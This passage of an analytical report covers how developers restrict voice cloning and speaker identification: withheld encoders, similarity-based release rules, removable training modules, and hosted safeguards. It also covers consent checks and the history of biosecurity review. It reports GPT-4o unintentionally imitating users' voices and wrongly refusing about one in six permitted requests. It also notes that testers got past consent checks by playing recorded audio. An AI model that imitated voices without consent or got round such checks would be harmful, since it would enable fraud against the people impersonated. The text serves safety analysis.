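Refusing to release a model can be good publicity. TechRadar's writer took Meta's refusal as a sign that Voicebox could fool most people, and praised the company for its restraint, but doubted that shareholders would let Meta withhold the model for long. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* reported that scientists considered VALL-E 2 too dangerous to release. Microsoft's own statement was milder, calling the model a research project and noting that it could be misused. Both articles turned a refusal into a claim about the model's quality that few outsiders could test.

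OpenAI also had a commercial interest. Fortune reported that it had applied to register the name Voice Engine as a trademark just over a week before the announcement. The announcement described what several business partners had made with the model. OpenAI could still have been worried about fraud, as it said, while hoping to sell the technology later, and the conditions it placed on partners lost it some customers.

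Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its weights for commercial reasons, just as they might out of caution. When the French developer Mistral released a synthesiser in March 2026 with weights for non-commercial use, VentureBeat wrote that every major competitor ran a proprietary service and sold access to its voices. Those companies would have kept their weights private whether or not voice cloning was dangerous.

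Mistral has since moved in the same direction. On 20 October 2026 it launched Voxtral 3, which has three recognisers and one synthesiser. According to Mistral's *Voice*, the synthesiser can use preset or cloned voices. Customers can use the models through Mistral's servers or contact its sales team to run the whole system on their own equipment. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) checked the licences and found that nobody can simply download any of the four models, a first for the Voxtral range.

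There is no good evidence that Voxtral 3 is another voice cloner withheld for safety. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* recommends the arrangement because it gives customers control over where their audio goes and whether anyone keeps it. Mistral withheld the recognisers along with the synthesiser, which a worry about cloning would not explain. Le Recul noticed that the per-minute price of transcription rose from one generation to the next, as one might expect from a company that wants more income from its models. On 1 December Mistral explained how it had built the recognisers and published a tool for comparing transcripts fairly, but *Voxtral Transcribe 3* still gives a price per minute for the models themselves.

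A company that publishes its recogniser and withholds its cloner is more likely to be acting on safety grounds, but the pattern isn't conclusive because synthesis can also bring in more money. Mistral charges $13 per million characters of synthesised speech, or roughly 65 cents for an hour of talk (about 50,000 characters). An hour of transcription with Mistral's cheaper model costs 21 cents at the launch price. A company that cared only about revenue might also choose to give away the recogniser to attract developers.

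Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice is the most convincing case of a safety motive, because the company had already received the attention from publishing the model, and taking it down meant admitting that its request to use the cloner only for research had failed. But the withdrawal came too late to keep the model from anyone determined to get it. Microsoft said little about its reasons for withholding VALL-E, but that decision probably delayed fraudsters more because the best free alternative was much worse.

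For people who might receive a call in a cloned voice, the company's motive matters mainly because it affects how long the restriction will last. A company that withholds a voice cloner because it earns more from a hosted service may publish the weights when giving them away becomes the better way to win customers. Mistral went from downloadable models to hosted ones within a year, and nothing prevents it or a competitor from going back.

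## Releasing a synthesiser without its cloning component

In March 2026 Mistral released a speech synthesiser for download without a component needed to clone voices, so cloning worked only on the company's own servers. Withholding a component in this way gives developers an alternative to keeping a whole model private or releasing a voice cloner to everyone. Anyone can download the model and generate speech, but they have to go through the developer to clone a particular person's voice.

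### How a synthesiser produces a voice

Mistral's model, which Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026) describe in *Voxtral TTS*, has a fairly typical design. Its main part, the backbone, is a language model with 3.4 billion parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces speech as tokens too, one 80-millisecond frame at a time. For each frame, it outputs one of 8,192 "semantic" tokens, which mostly encode the words.

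A smaller network with 390 million parameters then adds 36 "acoustic" tokens, each with 21 possible values, for the finer details of the sound. It uses flow matching, as Voicebox did, and takes eight steps per frame. Finally, a codec, a program that compresses and restores sound, converts the frames into audio. A two-second sentence takes 25 frames, or 925 tokens.

The codec makes the backbone's job manageable. Sound at this quality consists of 24,000 separate values per second, far too many for a language model to predict one by one. With 12.5 frames a second, the compressed version needs only

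12.5 × (log₂ 8,192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits per second,

compared with about 384,000 for an ordinary uncompressed recording.

The model still needs an input that specifies the voice. In Voxtral TTS, the user supplies a recording of 3 to 30 seconds, and the codec's encoder, the half that compresses sound, turns it into the same kind of tokens. The backbone processes these before the text and then generates speech in the same voice, so the codec's encoder also serves as the speaker encoder. Other synthesisers use a separate network, which reduces the recording to a list of numbers called an embedding.

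A preset voice is the speaker encoder's output for one recording, which the developer has computed in advance. The developer can publish that output and withhold the encoder. People who download the model can then generate any speech in the preset voices, but they lack the encoder needed to convert a new recording into a form the backbone can use. Microsoft supplied the voices for VibeVoice-Realtime this way.

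Speech recognisers contain many of the same parts as synthesisers. Whisper also has an encoder that takes in sound and a network that predicts tokens, but its tokens are text. The French laboratory Kyutai built a recogniser and a synthesiser on one design, which handles text and audio as parallel streams. The model speaks if the audio runs slightly behind the text, and transcribes if the text runs behind the audio.

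Cloning is easier to remove from a synthesiser than speaker recognition is from a speech recogniser. A synthesiser with preset voices needs no audio input, so it works without an audio encoder. A recogniser must process audio that carries the speaker's voice along with the words, so its developer has no equally simple way to remove the part that could identify people and still leave a working transcriber.

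### Mistral gave no reason

Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) announced the synthesiser on 23 March and invited people to try it on the company's website, with one of Mistral's voices or a recording of their own. The downloadable version came with "several reference voices". The model card, Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, gives the number as 20 and refers readers to the company's hosted service for "voice customization".

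The download lacks the weights of the codec's encoder, which cloning requires. Mistral describes the 300-million-parameter codec as symmetric, so the encoder probably has about 150 million parameters, less than 4% of the whole model.

Mistral did not explain the difference between the two versions or mention the missing weights in the announcement, the model card or the paper. Someone who read only the paper's abstract would expect the download to clone voices, since the abstract describes generating speech from three seconds of reference audio and then links to the weights.

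Mistral might have withheld the cloning component to prevent fraud or to sell cloning itself. It charged $16 per million characters for the hosted version and advertised it to businesses that wanted their own voices. Mistral says the download's ban on commercial use comes from the licences of the preset recordings, so the ban isn't evidence of caution. On misuse, the model card tells users to obey the law and respect other people's rights. Mistral later offered no downloads at all for Voxtral 3, which fits the commercial explanation slightly better but doesn't rule out fraud prevention.

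### Kyutai's change of policy

On 3 July 2025 Kyutai published Kyutai TTS, a synthesiser that takes its voice from a 10-second sample. The company said it was holding back the cloning capability "to prevent abuse". It withheld the speaker encoder, which it calls the voice embedding model, so that people could clone a voice only with the speaker's consent. It gave users a collection of ready-made embeddings instead.

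Kyutai had also considered a watermark, but rejected it because users could switch it off and because the watermarks in existing synthesisers did not survive compression by Kyutai's own codec. Withholding the encoder was a better safeguard for an open release, because supplying a missing encoder is harder than removing a watermark.

Kyutai took most of the voices for its model from research recordings and asked volunteers to donate more. Between June 2025 and February 2026 it received 374 submissions, of which 228 passed verification. The collection helps users who want a greater choice of accents, but it doesn't suit a patient who is losing her voice, because she would have to publish her voice for everyone to use it herself. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* for the project warns donors that the laboratory has limited means of enforcing its rules once a voice is public. Kyutai promises to delete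 a voice on request, but it cannot delete copies other people have already made.

Preset voices don't guarantee consent either, so a developer that withholds the encoder still has to choose its presets carefully. One of Kyutai's comes from a 1940 broadcast by Charles de Gaulle, who died in 1970. The laboratory reasoned that the recording was probably out of copyright, but that doesn't mean anyone agreed to the imitation. A fake telephone call from de Gaulle would deceive few people, whereas a preset based on a living politician would give everyone who downloaded the model a clone of that person's voice.

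In January 2026 Kyutai released *Pocket TTS*, a much smaller synthesiser, this time with cloning. According to its model card, the model is open to anyone who shares their contact details and accepts conditions that forbid cloning a voice "without explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai says the model has 100 million parameters and produces speech about six times faster than real time on two processor cores of a MacBook Air. *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026) reports that it needs five seconds of someone's voice and also copies the acoustics of the room.

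Kyutai also publishes a version that cannot clone voices. *Pocket TTS 100M ONNX INT8*, an adaptation for voice assistants, deliberately uses that version with a single preset voice. A voice assistant needs only one voice, so users of products like this lose very little with the safer version.

Kyutai withheld cloning from a model with well over a billion parameters, then six months later offered it in one that runs on a laptop. Neither the model card nor the project's main page explains the change. The conditions may deter people who don't want to leave a name, and they make it clear that impersonation breaks the rules, but a fraudster can give false contact details. Kyutai's list of projects that use Pocket TTS includes a mod for the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* that lets players talk to any named character and hear replies in that character's original voice. Kyutai does not say whether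 the actors agreed to this use of their voices.

### Testing similarity as a release rule

Kyutai published another synthesiser with cloning included, a 750-million-parameter model trained on public data so that researchers could make fair comparisons. On the model card, Kyutai reports a speaker similarity of 74.9%, compared with 80.9% for its main model. It says the lower figure is in line with existing models such as CSM, and concludes that the smaller model "seems safe to open source".

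This amounts to a simple marginal-risk rule under which a developer may publish a cloner if its imitations are no closer to the original voice than those of models people can already get. The rule uses a published number that other people can check, which Mistral did not offer. Whether the rule works depends on what that number measures.

Speaker similarity usually comes from software built for speaker recognition. The software turns the original recording and the clone into two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates how nearly they point in the same direction:

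similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1, or 100%, means the two point in the same direction. The table shows the scores Kyutai published with its main model, based on 15 English news articles.

| System | Similarity to the speaker | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| CSM | 82.5% | Download |
| Kyutai TTS | 77.1% | Download, without cloning |
| Chatterbox | 70.3% | Download |
| Dia | 69.7% | Download |
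| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 57.4% | Hosted service |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 48.3% | Hosted service |
| Orpheus | 34.6% | Download |

By these figures, the main model that Kyutai withheld cloned voices less accurately than CSM, which anyone could download. If matching CSM makes a model safe to publish, Kyutai could have published its main model too. The main model scored 80.9% on one test and 77.1% on the other. That 3.8-point difference is more than half the six-point gap between the main model and the one Kyutai thought safe to open.

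Scores vary even more between languages. Liu and colleagues tested Voxtral TTS in nine languages and found similarities from 58.7% in French to 83.9% in Hindi. If a rule allowed the release of any model scoring below 75%, Voxtral would have met it in five of the languages and failed it in the other four, although the weights are the same in all nine. Developers also use different scoring software, so the same limit may be stricter for one developer than for another.

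The most serious problem is that the score does not measure whether a clone deceives people. The ElevenLabs models are near the bottom of Kyutai's table, but listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues mistook clones made with the company's service for the real speaker about 80% of the time. The two tests may have used different versions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a clone scoring 50% or 60% can be good enough for fraud, in which case a limit of 75% would allow models that are already dangerous.

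Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In Dutch, Voxtral scored 72.0% for similarity as measured by software and ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 scored 59.8%, but native speakers who judged the clones for likeness and naturalness preferred Voxtral only 49.4% of the time. Once a clone is close enough to the original voice, a higher similarity score seems to make little difference to listeners.

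Kyutai was probably right that its smaller model added little risk, because CSM and other cloners were already public, but the similarity score alone was weak evidence of this. A better test would be to play clones over a telephone line to people who know the speaker and count how many mistake the clone for the real person. The clones would be made from the shortest sample the model accepts, since that determines how many people a fraudster can imitate. A developer could use the similarity score to decide which models need this test, but a low score should not be enough to approve a release.

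### Separating capabilities during training

Mistral and Kyutai could withhold cloning because their designs happened to put it in a component they could leave out. Most hazardous capabilities are not in a separate component. A language model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, is spread through the same parameters as its knowledge of ordinary biology. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to separate hazardous capabilities during training, mostly with text models.

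The most direct method is to leave the hazardous material out of the training data, as some developers of biological models do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

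A filter can be more precise if it removes single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing tokens slowed learning of the filtered subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power, and that the effect was greater in larger models.

Filtering requires someone to label the data, and labelling mistakes let hazardous material through. It also produces only one version of the model, so a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge would require a second model trained from scratch.

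Some newer methods keep the material in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to certain parameters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia with a small set of parameters reserved for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only those parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology.

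The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had learned biology and then gone through "unlearning", a process meant to erase that knowledge, recovered it in 50 steps. The method required about 5% or 6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

It also worked well when labels were missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers removed the reserved parameters, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues think that once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, they also store what the model learns from unlabelled material on it. But their largest model had only 254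 million parameters, and neither Spanish nor Wikipedia's biology articles are hazardous.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used models of up to five billion parameters and more realistic subjects. They added a removable module for each of four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so a single training run yields 16 versions of the model. They compared five of these versions with models trained on filtered data. The filtered-data models performed similarly but required five times as much training.

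The researchers measured what remained after removal as the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same performance on the subject, so a result of 1 means nothing is missing. When only half of the training data had labels, the result was 0.60 for the modules and 0.85 for filtering, so the modules removed considerably more. A result of 0.60 still leaves a good deal of ability, partly because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. The researchers also used only about half a million tokens to try to restore the missing subjects, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of them. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in its production models and may never do so.

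Both of these methods require a developer to plan the separation before training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started with already trained models that divide much of their work among many small networks called experts. They added eight new experts to each layer, trained the model to move its hazardous knowledge into them, and then removed them. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. A general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss on biology and health questions.

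Jin and colleagues then put the models through ordinary further training. The score of the best unlearned model rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while theirs rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. The two models were trained differently, because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before the further training and cut them out again afterwards, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the experts. The result shows that a developer can keep improving a model without undoing the separation, although on another model, Intern-S2, the score rose to 55.0% even with the experts in place. It doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge the public version would regain if someone else trained it further.

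All five of these teams worked with text models, and voice cloning differs from knowledge of a subject in how much it relies on the user's input. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt. A voice cloner depends on such input, because it copies the voice from a sample the user provides and has usually not been trained on recordings of that person. Leaving someone's recordings out of the training data would therefore not protect them.

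A developer would instead have to either prevent the model from learning to imitate samples, perhaps by training it on a few consenting speakers, or confine that skill to a separate module. Training on fewer speakers might make the preset voices worse, because synthesisers learn natural speech from large and varied collections. A separate module would avoid this problem if it worked. The encoders withheld from Voxtral TTS and Kyutai TTS are already a simple version of one.

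### How long the separation lasts

Outsiders have restored withheld functions in some open-weight models. A developer that withholds a speaker encoder should expect this to be possible, because the published backbone can still speak in many voices and lacks only a way to receive new ones. Leaving data out of training is more durable in principle, because the model never acquires the ability.

Withholding a component still does more than Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice, which came after volunteers had copied the complete cloner. Nobody can copy an encoder that was never published, unless it leaks. How much fraud this prevents depends on which other cloners people can download. When Mistral withheld its encoder in March 2026, Pocket TTS and Qwen's cloner had each been available for about two months, so withholding it probably mainly protected Mistral's own service. Kyutai may have achieved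 more by withholding its encoder in July 2025, although CSM was already available.

Once a developer has published the weights, it can't fix a flaw in how cloning was separated from synthesis, so it should decide whether to publish on the assumption that someone will eventually restore cloning. If that would be acceptable, withholding the cloning component is an easy way to reduce casual misuse in the meantime. If not, the developer should keep the whole model on its own servers.

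### What recognisers contribute to synthesisers

Withholding the speaker encoder does not stop other developers from building complete cloners, using speech recognisers to transcribe their training data as VALL-E's researchers did. Kyutai trained its main synthesiser on 2.5 million hours of publicly available audio and used Whisper to transcribe it. Just listening to that much audio would take 1,250 people a year of full-time work. At OpenAI's price for hosted transcription, the job would have cost about $900,000, but Kyutai avoided that charge by running the published model itself.

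Mistral used speech recognisers at several stages of building Voxtral TTS. Its own transcription model labelled the training audio. Mistral also used Whisper to help train the codec, matching the codec's semantic tokens to Whisper's internal representations of the same speech. Later, Mistral had the synthesiser produce several versions of each sentence and trained it to produce speech more like the better ones, chosen partly by how many words were wrong and partly by how closely the voice matched the sample. This training reduced the number of wrong words in every language but Hindi, but it hardly changed how closely the cloned voices matched the samples.

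OpenAI therefore helped other developers build cloners while it withheld its own. Withholding one more English recogniser today would make almost no difference, because developers have many to choose from and Mistral can use its own. Withholding could matter much more in a language with plenty of recorded speech but few transcripts. The first good recogniser in such a language would bring subtitles and dictation to people who had neither, and give developers the labelled speech they need to build the first good voice cloner.

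## Controlling cloning and identification in hosted services

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can offer some of its functions and withhold others without altering the weights. For example, it can limit which customers may submit a voice to clone and check generated speech before the user hears it. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests.

### How OpenAI limited GPT-4o

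OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, handles text, sound and images in a single neural network. Because the same network processes the user's speech and generates the spoken reply, OpenAI could not prevent cloning by leaving out an encoder, as Mistral and Kyutai later did with their synthesisers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice during testing, which nobody had intended.

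To address this, OpenAI trained the model to keep to its assigned voice, using speech in preset voices created with voice actors as examples of good replies. It also built a separate classifier that monitors the speech as the model generates it and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset.

In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, a recall of 1.0. The tests included other preset voices, human speakers, and clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

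Precision depends on how common departures are among the test clips, so these figures don't measure how often the classifier interrupts ordinary users. If half the clips were departures, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the ordinary clips. At that error rate, if the model strayed from its voice in one real conversation in 1,000, the classifier would cut off about 42 ordinary conversations for every real departure. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary. Still, it makes sense to accept some false alarms, because a needless interruption makes the user restart, while a missed clone could help someone commit fraud.

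OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. The model may name a speaker if the content of the recording reveals who it is, or if the words are a famous quotation. It should answer "Abraham Lincoln" when someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but refuse to name a celebrity who reads a random sentence. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The share of permitted requests that it answered rose from 70% to 83%, so the released version still wrongly refused about one in six.

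Outside researchers found the refusals less consistent. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to refuse one test of whether two recordings had the same speaker, but answered another that was essentially the same. *The Model Hears You* (2025) describes a collection of clips of well-known people whom GPT-4o had correctly named from their voices. The researchers kept only the successes, so the collection shows that the ability remained after OpenAI had trained the model to refuse, but not how often the model could do this.

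An external check is also harder to build for identification than for cloning. A classifier can detect cloning by comparing the output voice with an approved one, but a name in a reply could come from the speaker's voice or from somebody in the recording saying "Hello, Sarah".

### What OpenAI's voice products allow now

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the default voice model in ChatGPT with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes nine preset voices in ChatGPT and safeguards against imitating a real person. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests in which people tried to make the model impersonate and identify people with all external safeguards switched off. It reports that in early rounds the model already followed OpenAI's policy on cloning and impersonation. The card gives no precision or recall for a voice classifier,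 so outsiders can't tell whether that safeguard has improved since GPT-4o.

Developers who use OpenAI's API have more choice of voices than ChatGPT users. OpenAI lets each organisation save up to 100 voices created from written descriptions. The descriptions must not ask for the voice of a named person or a child. Customers approved for cloning can create up to 20 voices from recordings. This limit would hardly affect an audiobook publisher, but it would hamper a fraudster who wanted a different relative's voice for every call.

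### Checking that the speaker agreed

A service that offers voice cloning needs a way to tell a willing speaker from a victim. OpenAI asks the speaker to read aloud a fixed sentence of consent in one of 16 languages, and rejects the recording if the wording differs. OpenAI publishes the sentence in its documentation, so an impostor would know in advance what to fake.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" that requires the speaker to read a new text aloud each time. A language model writes the text, which is a statement of consent that names the cloning system, followed by a remark on an everyday topic to capture a wider range of sounds. The cloner starts only after a speech recogniser checks that the speaker has read the text correctly. In the basic version, the cloner copies the voice from this recording, so nobody can submit one person's consent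 with another person's voice. Hugging Face also recommends accepting sound only from a live microphone. It admits that someone could still fake the reading with another synthesiser.

Until September 2026, a business using Speechify's API could clone someone's voice after supplying that person's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the new process, in which the service issues a short-lived, single-use phrase, transcribes the speaker's reading of it, and compares the voice with the sample. Speechify also refuses a request if the account holder reads the phrase on the speaker's behalf.

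Google offers "voice replication" for its Gemini speech models. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* says customers must supply a sample of the voice and a recording of consent. How well this protects people depends on whether Google checks that both recordings come from the same person.

Some services apply strict checks to only some of their clones. The Turkish service that *Alania-2* describes requires a live reading and a speaker match for its professional clones. For instant clones, which would suit a fraudster who wants a voice quickly, it relies on the user's word.

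| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box | The user claimed to have permission | Whether the speaker knows anything about it |
| Reading a fixed phrase | The recording contains words of consent | Whose voice it is, and when they said it |
| Reading a new phrase | Someone produced the recording for this request | Whether a person or a synthesiser spoke |
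| Matching the two voices | The consent and the sample sound like the same person | Whether the consent recording is itself a clone |
| Recording live | The sound arrived through a microphone at that moment | Whether it came from a person or a loudspeaker |
| Verifying the account | Who is responsible for the request | Whether the speaker agreed |

Asking the speaker to read a new phrase and matching their voice to the recording stops someone from cloning a voice from an old speech or a social media video. A good clone made elsewhere could pass both checks, but a fraudster who can already produce one has little reason to trick a service that uses them into making another. The checks mostly push fraudsters towards services without them and towards downloadable cloning tools.

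Account verification helps investigators after a fraud, as shown when they traced the fake Biden call to the people behind it. It is also the only check in the table that still works when the fake sounds perfect, if the company asks for more than an email address.

The strictest consent checks also exclude people who can no longer speak. A young patient whose doctors restored her voice from the soundtrack of a school video could not have read a new sentence in that voice. A service could make an exception if a hospital vouched for the patient, but someone would have to review each case.

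### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published an assessment of voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio and checked for any technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. The assessment, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

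Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. IT Brew (2025) reports that they asked researchers only to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a real-time recording, but the researchers got around this by playing existing audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript had the best safeguard, a spoken consent statement that was hard to fake without a clone from another service.

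The researchers also found that Descript, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT asked new customers for only a name and an email address, Claburn reports in The Register. Descript was therefore the strictest of the six companies about the speaker's consent but among the least strict about the customer's identity.

According to Biometric Update, one company replied that it already screened customers and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. Blocking might have prevented the fake Biden call, but it can't protect Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, whose voice wouldn't be on any company's list.

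The assessment is more than 18 months old, and at least one of the companies has changed its rules. But a later test of Speechify found problems similar to those Consumer Reports described. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tested the company's consumer products. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that Speechify's Studio product prompted users to read a script aloud but accepted recordings of completely different words. It also alleges that the students could clone Biden's voice from a speech and make the clone repeat the message of the New Hampshire call.

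The organisation making these allegations wants regulators to act against Speechify, but its tests would be easy to repeat. The complaint concerns the consumer products and predates the September change to the API, so the new rules for business customers don't show that Speechify has fixed the problem. A fraudster will use whichever product has the weakest check, and the Studio plan that includes cloning costs $19 a month.

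### Microsoft's Limited Access rules

Microsoft restricts cloning and identification under a single policy. *Microsoft Restricts Custom Voice and Facial Recognition AI Access* describes the stricter rules the company introduced for both in 2022, when it also stopped selling tools that infer people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Customers of its Azure cloud platform must register for each restricted function and state their intended purpose. Microsoft accepts only "managed" customers, who work directly with its account teams, and rejects applications from personal email addresses. Approved customers may use the function only for the approved purpose.

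The restrictions cut across modalities, as the table shows.

| Type of data | Restricted | Available without this registration |
|---|---|---|
| Speech output | Professional custom voices, talking avatars | Preset voices |
| Speech input | Speaker recognition | Transcription |
| Images | Matching or identifying faces, recognising celebrities | Ordinary image description |

In each row, Microsoft restricts the functions that involve a particular person's identity. Because it approves purposes as well as functions, it can let a bank compare a customer's selfie with one account and refuse to let someone identify strangers in a crowd.

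The policy still applies. Microsoft's April 2026 list included custom voices, speaker recognition and face identification, although a listed service may no longer be open to new customers. In May, a reply on the company's support site confirmed that custom voices require registration, managed status and an approved purpose (Microsoft Q&A, 2026).

Microsoft has been less consistent outside Azure. In August 2025 its research division published VibeVoice-TTS, which let anyone clone a voice without registering, while Azure customers still needed approval to create a professional custom voice.

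Microsoft also offers speaker recognition in Teams. Microsoft (2025) announced a feature that prompts people to register their voices by speaking during a meeting, so that Teams can identify them in meeting rooms and improve transcripts. The rollout was due to begin in June 2026, and the feature would be on by default for businesses, though administrators could turn it off. Identifying colleagues who have registered is much less intrusive than identifying strangers on a tapped line. But an employee may find it hard to decline when the prompt appears in front of a manager, and the feature creates a searchable record of who said what.

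### What watermarks add

Consent checks apply before someone clones a voice, while a watermark helps afterwards because a matching detector can find it in the finished speech. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* says the company marks all of that model's speech with its SynthID watermark. OpenAI adopted SynthID for supported GPT-Live audio in July 2026 and extended its public verification tool to audio files.

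A journalist who receives a suspicious recording of a politician could use such a tool before publishing it. It would not help a mother in the middle of a scam call. A negative result also proves little, because the recording could come from a service that adds no watermark, or processing could have destroyed the watermark.

Kyutai decided against watermarking partly because its own codec removed the watermarks. A codec that compresses speech heavily tends to discard inaudible details, and watermarks are designed to be inaudible. Kyutai's early experiments date from 2025, so they don't establish how well today's SynthID would survive, but they suggest that watermarks are more useful for catching careless users of hosted services than for tracing someone who wants to hide where a recording came from.

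### What hosted control costs

To check consent, a service has to collect and often keep more information about people's voices. Speechify stores the recording of the phrase as proof of consent. OpenAI offers some customers "Zero Data Retention", under which it doesn't store their content, but they can't create voices on those terms. Google keeps a replicated voice until a year after its last use, or gives the customer a key that expires after seven days. A company that stores thousands of voices alongside proof of who they belong to is an attractive target for people who want to clone voices without consent.

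Services can avoid some of this data collection. The Alania-2 service asks for separate consent before comparing voices and never stores the numerical descriptions it uses to compare them. It deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. But matching two voices still requires speaker recognition, which is itself hazardous.

Monitoring has a similar drawback. GPT-Live's safeguards check what both the user and the model say during the conversation. A clinic that runs its own transcriber avoids this monitoring.

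Researchers also lose access when companies restrict functions. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) was intended to test how well commercial speaker-verification services resist impersonation. By early 2025 the main providers restricted or prohibited such academic tests, and the researchers asked for permission but did not get it. They tested publicly available models from Alibaba and NVIDIA instead, and expect their results to apply to commercial services too. A bank that uses one of those services has to trust that expectation or accept the provider's own assurances. Consumer Reports could test cloning products because anyone could open an account. If every company adopted Microsoft's rules, outsiders would find it much harder to discover whether the safeguards worked. Providers could solve this by letting approved researchers test restricted functions on volunteers' voices.

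Customers also depend on decisions they can't control. Speechify switched off its old consent method with less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered cloning without verified consent a safety liability. The decision was probably right, but any business that had not updated its software could no longer create voices. Availability can also depend on location. xAI, the developer of Grok, offers custom voices only in the United States, and not in Illinois, where Meta settled claims under the state's biometric privacy law.

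This dependence could have permanent consequences for someone who is losing the ability to speak. A patient with motor neurone disease might create a copy of her voice soon after diagnosis and not need it for two years. Under Google's rules, the service would delete the copy after a year without use. She could upload her old recordings again, but by then she might be unable to record her consent. A downloaded cloner would keep working as long as she had a computer to run it, and no company could withdraw it.

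## How life-science review separates dangerous research from the rest

Governments have spent more than 20 years trying to separate a few dangerous biology experiments from many useful ones. AI developers have a similar problem with speech models, which are also dual use. American officials first sorted research mainly by two lists, one of germs and one of effects the work might have on them. In July 2026 they dropped the list of germs and kept the list of effects.

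### The Fink report's seven experiments

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and some scientists asked whether the team should have published the result. Later that year, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, then set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to find ways to prevent the misuse of biology without stopping legitimate research.

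The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report, lists seven "experiments of concern". These would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to useful drugs, make it more deadly, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it evade tests, or make it easier to use as a weapon. Under the report's proposal, biologists would need approval for such work from the safety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 American institutions.

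All seven describe the results of an experiment, so a scientist who made a virus spread more easily would need approval whether she had edited its genes or let it evolve in the laboratory. A colleague who used the same gene-editing tools on yeast would not need it.

The Fink committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed a national board of advisers, which the government created as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a training course, the Fink report remains the most influential document on biosecurity since the September 2001 attacks.

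### The dispute over the bird flu papers

The board faced its hardest case in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but almost all of them had caught it from birds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Supporters thought the research would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape, or that somebody could follow the published method and start a pandemic.

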